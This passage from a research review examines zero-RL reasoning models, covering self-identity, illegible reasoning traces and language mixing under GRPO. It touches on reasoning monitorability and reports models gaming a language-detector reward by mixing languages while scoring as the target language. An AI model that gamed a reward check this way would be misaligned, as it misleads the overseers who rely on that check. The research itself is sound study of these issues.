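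Tuning changed whether the models' answers used that information. Answers about authorship became less accurate on average, but on negated statements tuning corrected the answers of several base models that had failed to use what their activations contained. In the authorship tests, Laubrock could trace the change stage by stage in two models. It happened during supervised fine-tuning and involved early layers of the network, so it was not just a change of wording at the end. A model that skips this stage may therefore hold information that its answers don't reflect, at least on subjects it didn't practise during RL.

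Tuning also seems to give models a more definite self. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that tuned models can recognise when they are generating the text in front of them, while base models cannot. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 open models a questionnaire with items such as "Even little things can make me happy". Tuning raised the score for warmth, absorption and sense of meaning in 62 of 67 pairs of base and tuned models, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that rise may be due to the test format, because base models saw a raw prompt and could reply only with numbers on the scale, while most tuned models used their normal chat interface.

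Some developers now deliberately train a model's identity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection fine-tuned its model, Beam, on handwritten and synthetic examples of Beam describing itself. Reflection then applied RL on questions about the model's identity, including attempts to talk it out of that identity, with a judge scoring the replies. The R1-Zero recipe includes no comparable identity training.

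RL on checkable tasks doesn't necessarily change an existing persona. OLMo 2's training ended with this type of RL, and in Šekrst's tests the share of first-person AI statements was 33.5% before that stage and 33.8% after. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the warmth scores of two larger OLMo 2 models changed by only 0.01 over the same stage. But the warmth score of Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, dropped from 0.75 to 0.64 during RL, and the later Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored 0.45, below the Olmo 3 base model's 0.51. Long RL on reasoning may weaken a manner that isn't rewarded, but two models are too few to establish this.

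### What zero-RL models say about themselves

Nobody appears to have systematically measured persona in zero-RL models. Plisiecki and colleagues tested models from DeepSeek and the Allen Institute, but not R1-Zero or Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The direct evidence is mostly about the voice in which zero-RL models reason.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports, without giving counts, that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person while solving a problem, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made this change because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. Annotators rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model then produced more examples like them. The team warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

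"We" is the usual pronoun in mathematical writing, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of it. Zero RL doesn't always lead to "we", since Olmo-3-7B's RL-Zero version nearly always uses "I" or "my".

R1-Zero can also sound as if it has a personality. In DeepSeek's best-known example, from partway through training, the model interrupted some algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." But Liu and colleagues found similar remarks in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. In one response, a calculation breaks off with "*awkward silence*", followed by a complaint about overthinking. Such remarks are more frequent in R1-Zero, so RL probably amplified a way of writing that the base model already had.

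The only clues to what R1-Zero would call itself come from related chat-tuned models. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) shows DeepSeek-V3 introducing itself as ChatGPT. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, DeepSeek V3 gave another model's name 16% of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time. These names could come from crawled web pages or from tuning data written by another company's model.

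A model that misidentifies itself may give the same wrong name each time or different ones. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a larger survey of 190 models, found that when the Allen Institute's Instruct models gave a wrong name, it was consistently ChatGPT. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers and claimed more than a dozen different identities. A zero-RL model seems more likely to vary, because nothing in its training rewards one name over another, but this is a guess. It would be easy to test by asking an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model who it is a few hundred times, with and without its training prompt, and asking its base model the same question.

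There is equally little evidence on whether zero-RL models stay within their own turn. A base model continuing a transcript may write the user's next message, and there seems to be no published count of how often models still do this after RL. A correctness reward only partly discourages it. A response that moves on to the user's turn without reaching an answer gets no reward. But Liu and colleagues' reward, for example, gives 1 to any response that contains the correct final answer, so a model could solve the problem, invent a follow-up question from the user and still receive the full reward.

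Repetition is a better-documented fault, although nobody has published a rate for it either. In *readability and language mixing issues*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user unakar reported testing many R1-Zero samples and finding them "quite normal". Others replied that they had seen mixed languages, and one quoted DeepSeek's introduction to the model, which lists "endless repetition" among its problems. The users' reports are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread posted logs. But DeepSeek used a repetition filter when it selected R1-Zero outputs as examples for R1.

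GRPO itself may contribute to runaway text. In its usual form, the algorithm divides each response's update by the length of the response. If response $i$ has advantage $A_i$ and contains $|o_i|$ tokens, each token gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Ordinary GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response and −0.000058 in a 10,000-token response. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. When Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation in a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's incorrect responses were substantially shorter than under ordinary GRPO.

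## Unreadable reasoning: how common it is and what causes it

DeepSeek named poor readability as one of R1-Zero's main drawbacks but gave no figure for how often it occurs. Later descriptions often repeat DeepSeek's account. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that run open models, has a model page, *DeepSeek* (2025), that lists "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" in DeepSeek's own words. The best-known attempt to measure the problem dates from 2025, and a rerun in 2026 cast serious doubt on part of it.

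### Five faults under one name

Some responses are hard to read only because of their formatting, and a patient reader can still follow the trace. The sentences make sense, but nothing separates the useful steps from the false starts, or the answer comes with no explanation. R1-Zero had the second problem when the part of its output meant for the user contained only the result.

Repetition is a different problem. A model stuck in a loop repeats the same phrase, sometimes until it reaches its length limit. The reasoning has stopped, even though each phrase may be in plain English.

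Other traces are terse but can be followed. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2026), in *the unintelligibility is ours*, gave DeepSeek V3.2, a later model than R1-Zero, logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model began in nearly complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog". The shorthand often saved no tokens, though it looks like a private code for saving them. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage of shorthand came to 89 tokens with the words written out in full. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the notes people write to themselves. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for long reasoning, which R1-Zero's reward did not include, so R1-Zero was under less pressure to write this way.

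Fluent sentences can also leave out too much. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a reasoning trace and had them finish the task. Across 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, the traces from the highest-scoring and the most efficient models helped the weaker models least.

Some reasoning is nonsense that no reader can follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Nonsense is the most worrying of the five for safety, because developers hope to read a model's reasoning to catch it planning something harmful.

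### Jose's study of 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 reasoning models. The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the multiple-choice options, which made them harder. For R1, Jose sampled three responses to each of the first 100 questions. GPT-4o then scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for harder-to-read text. In its explanations, GPT-4o called traces that scored 5 "moderately legible".

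R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 3.78. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. Jose reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning but then wrote coherent final responses. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more readable. Reasoning was less readable on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way.

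Jose also tested whether the unreadable text helped QwQ reach its answers. He cut each trace where it became illegible and had the model answer from the readable part alone, which reduced accuracy by 53%. The model needed something after the cut, but the cut removed all the later reasoning, including any sensible steps among the nonsense. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the nonsense itself helped.

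### The rerun with another provider

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, which passed his questions to a hosting company called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and had rarely seen anything like the traces in the study, suspected a badly configured server (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026). In his experience, such servers made R1 lapse into "token soup", his term for words that look almost randomly drawn from the model's vocabulary. One trace from the study includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

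To check, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on R1 with a different hosting company, Novita. The table compares the two runs. For Jose's run, it includes both the figures in the paper and those nostalgebraist calculated from the released data, because they differ slightly.

| R1 run | Mean illegibility | Scored 3 or more | Scored 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
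| Targon, as published | 4.30 | 70% | 29.4% | not given | not given | not given |
| Targon, recalculated | 4.305 | 79.3% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 33% | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5. The judge's complaints about the worst of them concerned repetitive explanations and confusing chemical notation.

The accuracy figures suggest that the fault was probably in Targon's setup. R1 got 40.3% of the science questions wrong on Targon and 28.8% wrong on Novita, whereas a fault in Novita's setup should have made R1 less accurate there. The difference in readability alone couldn't show which provider was at fault, because Novita could have been running an altered version of R1 that happened to write more clearly. On questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with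 48% of Novita's. Some of that larger gap could be chance, because nostalgebraist selected these questions by how badly the Targon run had gone, but this doesn't affect the overall figures.

Compression is another possible explanation, since hosting companies often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and this can damage the output. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies used the same 8-bit format. He couldn't compare them with an official version because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service.

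Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He had relied on OpenRouter's labels to choose providers, and said he should have measured how well R1 performed with each one. He still defends the finding that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and he thinks, without being confident, that the QwQ results depend less on the provider. He also points out that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be less useful than clear reasoning would have been. Nostalgebraist agrees, and had claimed only that Targon's garbled traces did no better than readable ones would have.

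### What the judge was scoring

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes a second attempt to reproduce the R1 result that also found no garbled traces. The attempt also used Novita, so it adds little evidence about other hosting companies. It rules out a change in the judge, because GPT-4o gave Jose's original traces much the same scores as before.

The QwQ result replicated, with new traces about as illegible as the originals by GPT-4o's scores, and possibly more so. But other judge models scored the same traces substantially differently, even with the same instructions. Part of the problem is that the score mixes several things. GPT-4o tended to rate a trace as less legible when it switched into Chinese, even though the Chinese nearly always made sense in context, and when it contained hesitation or reversals. Phrases such as "Wait, maybe I messed up" are signs of confusion,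 but they are easy to understand. Repetition had no clear link with higher illegibility scores.

An average score on this scale is therefore a poor measure of how often a model writes nonsense. A trace full of second thoughts can score worse than one that repeats itself, and long traces full of second thoughts are normal for reasoning models.

### The evidence on R1-Zero itself

The rerun tested R1, which DeepSeek had trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero had no such examples, so R1's readable reasoning does not show that R1-Zero's is readable. Nobody seems to have rechecked R1-Zero's score of 4.59. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that no company now hosts the model for others to query through an API, so anyone repeating the test would have to run the 671-billion-parameter model themselves.

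The original score looks doubtful, though, because R1-Zero scored only 0.29 points worse than R1, which DeepSeek trained partly to fix R1-Zero's readability. If a faulty server accounts for much of R1's score, a similar fault may account for much of R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's score may also have been about right, with only R1's inflated.

Other people who used R1-Zero in early 2025 had less trouble with it than DeepSeek's description suggests. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports results for both models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. R1-Zero solved 14% of the puzzles and R1 solved 15.8%. The testers found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's output, although its responses averaged 11,000 tokens, nearly twice the length of R1's.

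ARC Prize takes the result as a sign that SFT is unnecessary for readable reasoning in subjects where a program can check the answer. It describes the puzzles as similar to the maths and coding problems that R1-Zero trained on, so the finding may not extend to other subjects. It also doesn't say how many responses were coherent or how the testers judged coherence. The normal output that unakar reported on Hugging Face is consistent with the finding.

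These reports are compatible with DeepSeek's. The company saw far more of R1-Zero's output than anyone else, including responses from throughout training, so it would notice a fault in a few percent of responses that a casual user could easily miss. R1-Zero probably writes unreadable text at times, but the evidence that it often writes nonsense comes from a single study with a known problem in its method.

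### Possible causes

The explanation that follows most directly from the zero-RL recipe is that the reward ignores readability. Sullivan and Koller turn this into a mathematical argument. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is a prompt, and $P_{\mathrm{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts human text. It grows without limit as the model's probability for something people do write approaches zero.

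Sullivan and Koller prove that RL with a correctness reward doesn't limit how far a model's reasoning can drift, because the reward doesn't cover the reasoning. SFT does limit it, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples. This proves that RL allows unreadable reasoning, but Sullivan and Koller are clear that it doesn't prove RL causes it.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift reduces the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to give up readable reasoning to get the best performance. That conclusion goes further than the proof. A model that always gave the right answer in perfect English would also have infinite drift under this definition, because people sometimes get answers wrong and the model never would. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, but they still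 count it as language drift.

Their experiment is more informative about what happens in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's school word problems, using RL in some runs and SFT on worked solutions in others, with five random seeds for each. To measure readability, they showed three other small models parts of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. Traces from the RL versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B were harder to follow than those from the SFT versions, even when the versions had similar accuracy. The two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B barely differed.

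Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen had much less to learn. Before training, it reached the right answer on about 61% of problems, but it often lost credit by going on to write further questions. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure and had to find new ways of solving the problems. On this account, RL makes reasoning less readable when it creates an ability, but not when it only brings out an existing one. If so, most zero-RL models should stay fairly readable, since RL on maths seems mainly to make existing solutions more reliable.

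Three models are weak evidence for that rule. The experiment also compares RL with SFT instead of with the original base models, so some of the gap may come from SFT making the traces clearer. The drift was also mild. In one example, Llama confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The researchers say none of it was as bad as the worst reasoning from leading commercial models.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that early in RL training on correctness rewards, reasoning traces sometimes become a better guide to how the model reaches its answer. The effect depended heavily on the training data, particularly on how varied it was and whether it included instruction-following tasks.

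Length is another possible cause, because R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It seems to contribute to terseness, since DeepSeek V3.2's sentences became more clipped as its traces went on. But length alone isn't enough to produce nonsense. R1-Zero stayed coherent over an average of 11,000 tokens in ARC Prize's test, and R1's long traces were readable on Novita. Milder problems also occur in short responses, as Llama and Gemma drifted within 256 tokens.

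Length can make other faults more visible, however. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a nonsensical token at each step. The chance of at least one in a response of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - 0.9999^{n}$$

which is about 5% for a 500-token answer and 67% for an 11,000-token trace. One bad token can then lead to more, because the model has to continue from whatever it has just written. This may explain how a faulty server could produce garbled reasoning followed by a coherent final response, as Jose observed. The final response is short, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong.

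Sampling settings affect that chance. One of them, temperature, controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Jose recalled that a low temperature reduced illegible reasoning. The rerun kept his settings, so temperature can't easily explain the difference between Targon and Novita unless one of the companies failed to apply them properly.

A damaged deployment is the best explanation for R1's garbled traces. nostalgebraist found a different server problem on Microsoft's Azure service, where R1 often returned no final answer, apparently because it had reached its length limit while reasoning. But the deployment explanation has limits, because QwQ's scores stayed high in a rerun and DeepSeek observed R1-Zero's problems itself, presumably on servers it had configured correctly.

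### The dispute over what reinforcement learning does by default

The rerun grew out of a longer argument on the forum LessWrong about whether RL that rewards correct answers makes reasoning unreadable unless developers prevent it. Much of the argument concerned o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In o3's reasoning on GPQA questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

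Bronson Schoen, who had worked on published analyses of OpenAI models' reasoning, argued that reasoning drifts by default, with words gradually taking on new meanings, as in private notes that only their author can read. He did not mean that models invent a new language or inevitably write gibberish. R1-Zero was important evidence for him because DeepSeek reported the problem in a model with no training for readability, then had to add such training to make R1. When other companies' models reason in clear English, he suspected their developers had trained the reasoning to look that way, directly or by accident. Anthropic, for instance, has said it trained directly on the reasoning of some earlier Claude models.

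nostalgebraist replied that o3 is the exception. Models from many other developers reason much more clearly, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had more RL. If o3's style were the natural result of RL, he would expect other companies to have arrived at it by using a simple recipe and not worrying about readability. R1-Zero's recipe was roughly that, and as he remembered it, even R1-Zero was far easier to read than o3. He thinks the outcome depends on details of the training and on how the model wrote before RL began. 1a3orn likewise puts most of the style down to mid-training, and after looking at hundreds of traces from open models had not managed to reproduce Jose's nonsense in a natural way.

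Each side also complained that the other could explain away any result. Nostalgebraist said Schoen seemed to count unreadable models as evidence for his view while attributing readable ones to training that nobody outside the company could see. Schoen objected that his opponents blamed every unreadable model on a bug or a poor training setup, and that neither explained what DeepSeek had seen in R1-Zero.

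Schoen reports that samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training contain far fewer of the repeated strings, although words with new meanings already appear in them. This surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist. OpenAI's safety training included SFT on the reasoning itself, so the most extreme gibberish seems to have come largely from imitating examples. For nostalgebraist, this shows that training on reasoning doesn't reliably make it more readable, which makes it harder to assume that every model with readable reasoning is readable because of such training.

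Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less than it seems, because Schoen mainly defended gradual drift and nostalgebraist mainly disputed that RL leads to text like o3's. The evidence from zero RL fits a modest version of Schoen's view. Llama and Gemma drifted somewhat, Qwen hardly at all, and R1-Zero had faults that DeepSeek considered worth fixing but that outside testers rarely noticed. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models would allow a cleaner test. They are small enough to run without a hosting company, and their base model is public, so researchers could count the nonsensical passages before and after RL on the same server with the same settings.

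## Mixing languages within one response

A chat assistant should normally reason and answer in the language of the question. Some models trained by RL instead switch languages partway through, as R1-Zero did when it combined English and Chinese in one reasoning trace. Others do all their reasoning in English, even when the user writes in another language. A reader who knows the languages can usually still follow the reasoning, which distinguishes both behaviors from nonsense text.

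### How a reward can favour a language without measuring it

Take an invented example. A model mixes languages in 20% of its responses, and those responses are right 60% of the time. The other 80% are right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52, and the standard deviation of the reward is √(0.52 × 0.48), or about 0.50. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

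$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.52}{0.50} = +0.16 \qquad A_{\text{unmixed}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.52}{0.50} = -0.04$$

Mixing becomes more common even though the reward does not depend on language. If each round of training kept only the correct responses, the share of mixed responses would rise from 20% to 23% after one round and pass half after eight. This assumes that mixed responses are more accurate than the rest. If they were less accurate, mixing would decline.

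In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined a small reasoning model, Tina-Open-RS1, at successive stages of RL. The model mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed responses consistently did better than its single-language responses to the same question. Length could explain some of that advantage, because a longer response has more chances to switch languages.

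A second experiment deliberately created a strong link between language and reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chat-tuned Gemma model on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. On B questions, the model learned to answer correctly after reasoning in Chinese and to refuse after reasoning in English. On A questions, it learned the reverse. The team then ran 200 steps of RL on B questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. Chinese reasoning on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 38% to 87%. On A questions, Chinese reasoning also rose, from 40% to 95%, but accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

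This shows that a correctness reward can make a model prefer one language, and that the preference can carry over to questions where it does harm. It is only weak evidence of how often this happens to a base model, where nobody has deliberately made one language right and the other wrong.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which training only changes how often a model uses each of several fixed ways of responding. Way $i$ has a score $\eta_i$, a probability $w_i$ that grows with that score, and an average reward $r_i$. Training changes the score at the rate

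$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over all the ways of responding. Because of the factor $w_i$, common habits grow faster than rare ones. Suppose reasoning in English and reasoning in Chinese are equally accurate, and both beat some third habit. If English starts out four times as common, its score at first rises four times as fast. A language could therefore gain ground because it was common in pretraining, with no advantage in accuracy. The effect depends on the type of update, though. Under another standard method, natural gradient ascent, the ratio between two equally good habits stays fixed.

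### How often R1-Zero mixes languages

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to its base model, which DeepSeek pretrained on several languages, especially English and Chinese. The prompt template may also have contributed, because it placed every Chinese training question inside an English description of a user and an assistant.

DeepSeek doesn't report how often the mixing happens, but Li and colleagues measured it. They gave models the MATH-500 problems in English and in Chinese translation, then counted each switch between the two languages, ignoring formulas. The table shows the results for the Chinese problems.

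| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat tuning | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Zero RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples and RL | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat tuning | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
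| QwQ-32B-Preview | RL for reasoning | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |

R1-Zero never switched languages on the English problems. It switched on some of the Chinese problems, but on fewer than half as many as R1, which DeepSeek had trained partly to stop the mixing. When R1-Zero switched, it typically went into English and back once, but stayed in English longer than R1 did.

Li and colleagues point out that this contradicts DeepSeek's account, and suggest the reason may be that they used greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. If the chance of switching to English at a given point is 10%, ordinary sampling will produce the switch one time in ten and greedy decoding never will. DeepSeek also found that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, so these figures may not represent normal use.

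Li and colleagues conclude that RL on correct answers is the training stage that causes language mixing. The results for QwQ-32B-Preview and Tina-Open-RS1 support that, but those for R1-Zero, the only zero-RL model in the table, do not, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, switched languages three times as often. That comparison is unreliable, however, because DeepSeek-V3-Base often drifted into irrelevant text, so Li and colleagues left it out of their interpretation. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix languages, but nobody has shown that RL made it do so more than its base model did.

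### Where and when models switch

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested R1, smaller models trained to imitate it, and reasoning models from Alibaba and Google, but lacked the resources to run R1-Zero. They used school and university exam questions in 15 languages and logic puzzles in six. In the puzzles, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who from what they say.

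The models mixed languages mainly in their reasoning traces, while their final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. Wang, Lange and colleagues think this is because examples and rewards usually concern the final answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. That explanation fits R1-Zero less well because its reward also ignored the answer's language, although an answer that is just a number can't be in the wrong language.

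Harder questions led to more mixing. The team measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the text is spread more evenly over several. Entropy mostly increased as the puzzles grew from two characters to eight. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, it was 0.11 on elementary maths, 0.32 on high-school maths and 0.39 on college maths. Harder questions also produce longer traces, but length doesn't seem to fully explain the increase, because Li and colleagues found slightly more switches per token in longer responses from QwQ-32B-Preview.

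R1's entropy also varied with the language of the question. It was 0.02 on English puzzles and 0.08 on Chinese ones, but 0.48 on French ones. R1-Zero's training questions were all in English or Chinese, so its behaviour could be worse in French or Hindi than on MATH-500.

Li and colleagues also found that when QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages, it most often borrowed a short phrase. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, for example, it wrote the English word "undefined", which is one token, while the Chinese alternatives are two tokens and more ambiguous. It also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

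### Dropping the user's language altogether

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-3B-Base, so their models count as zero-RL models. They trained separate copies on English, Chinese and German versions of the same maths data, and trained other copies on that data with SFT. The table shows how often each model responded in the language of the question.

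| Training | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 99.4% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| RL in English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| RL in Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RL in German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| SFT in Chinese | 99.7% | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| SFT in German | 94.2% | 85.5% | 99.1% |

The paper's text gives 99.7% consistency for the model fine-tuned on Chinese, but that is its score on English questions, and it scored 98.9% on Chinese ones.

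RL on Chinese questions stopped the model from reasoning consistently in Chinese, while RL on English questions did little harm to that consistency. The selection example suggests why. The base model already departed from Chinese on about 9% of Chinese questions. If those responses were right more often than the ones in Chinese, training on Chinese questions would have repeatedly rewarded them. The English run had no Chinese questions, so it could not reward English responses to them.

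Some responses mixed languages. The German-trained model correctly solved a German problem about a cake sale, working in English but keeping a German noun, as in "Calculate the revenue from Kekse" (biscuits).

Other base models are less prone to shifting away from Chinese. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) also found that GRPO moves reasoning towards the dominant language of pretraining, but the shift was minimal for Chinese and Japanese, moderate for Korean, and catastrophic for Thai and Ukrainian. Difficulty contributed here too, as one model kept reasoning in the same language when trained only on school word problems but stopped doing so when the researchers added harder ones.

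Fine-tuning on examples doesn't keep a model reasoning in the question's language if later training rewards only correctness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 500,000 English reasoning examples and 50,000 in five other languages. After this, 79% of its reasoning steps on French questions were in French, and 97% on Japanese questions were in Japanese. RL for correct answers then reduced these figures to 3% and 0%. A chat-tuned model can therefore lose this norm as thoroughly as a zero-RL model if the reward doesn't maintain it.

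### Rewarding consistency, and what it costs

When DeepSeek built R1, it added a language consistency reward, calculated over the reasoning trace:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The team added this score directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose mixed responses in the invented example have 90% of their words in the target language. Their average reward becomes 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and that of unmixed responses becomes 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so mixing no longer has an advantage. Heavier mixing would now earn less than not mixing, but a response with only a few foreign words would still earn more. This may be why R1 switched languages in 27% of Li and colleagues' Chinese problems while keeping over 99% of its text in Chinese.

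DeepSeek tested the language reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without it. This model had already learned from example reasoning, so the test is only indirect evidence about R1-Zero. Language consistency gradually fell during RL without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, maths performance was comparable and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek shows the results as curves and gives no figure for the drop in coding performance. Li and colleagues and Wang, Lange and colleagues, among others, later took this result as a sign that mixing helps reasoning. A slight drop on one of two tests in one small model is weak evidence for that.

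Huang and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. When they weighted correctness and consistency equally in the German run, consistency on German questions rose from 0.0% to 99.9%, but average accuracy over six languages fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, still well above the base model's 30.9%. Prompts that told the models which language to use lowered accuracy sharply only when the model changed language. In the Chinese run, the prompt raised consistency to 99.6% and lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 53.7%, but in the German run it left German consistency at 0.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

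Part of the loss from the consistency reward may come from its design. If correctness and consistency have equal weight, a wrong answer in German earns as much as a right answer in English. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *GRPO Beyond English* by giving only correct answers a language bonus, which was worth half as much as correctness. They trained nine models in 11 languages, rewarding English reasoning in some runs and reasoning in the question's language in others. On average, English reasoning was only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

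Dobler and colleagues could reward a model for using a language only if it sometimes did so already, so they required at least 2.5% of its initial traces to be in that language. The Qwen3 base models consistently met this condition, whereas most of the chat-tuned Qwen3 models met it only for Chinese. In this respect, the base models started out closer to what a non-English user would want.

How quickly training enforces language consistency also seems to matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared three kinds of RL on two Qwen3 models. The first rewarded only correctness. The second added a small bonus if a language detector judged the whole response to be in the user's language. The third checked the response line by line, and the share of lines required to be in the user's language rose gradually from 10% to 95%. The table shows averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai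 on a set of hard maths problems.

| Reward | 4B: steps in user's language | 4B: accuracy | 8B: steps in user's language | 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1% | 32.9% | 7% | 40.0% |
| Plus whole-response check | 93% | 26.8% | 98% | 31.8% |
| Plus gradual line-by-line check | 98% | 33.0% | 98% | 38.3% |

The gradual method made the models almost fully consistent and reduced their accuracy little or not at all. The comparison is imperfect because the models in the third row started from different examples, in which English and the user's language alternated. But it suggests that much of the accuracy loss in other studies came from forcing the change too abruptly.

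### When a model games the language check

A language reward works only as well as the program that detects the language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, designed a strict version for a model called M-Thinker. A response lost all other reward unless the detector found only the user's language in both the reasoning and the answer. A judge model also gave correct responses a bonus for reaching the same intermediate results as the model's own English reasoning. They reported nearly 100% language consistency.

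Wang, Liu and colleagues reran this method on their Qwen3 models and found that the models could game it. In one response to a Thai maths question, the model switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line, and used a few Korean words. The detector still scored the text as more than 99.9% Thai. The judge's bonus rewarded reasoning that resembled the model's English reasoning, and the model needed only enough Thai to score well on the detector. The whole-response check mostly worked without the judge's bonus, so the combination of the two probably caused the problem.

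Zhang and colleagues measured consistency with the same detector they used in training, so a response like this would have counted as a success. Their own models may not have behaved this way, since those models started from distilled versions of R1. The line-by-line check could also miss mixed languages if a model packed its English into one very long line. Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for this and found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of the longest lines.

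### Useful computation or a leftover of pretraining

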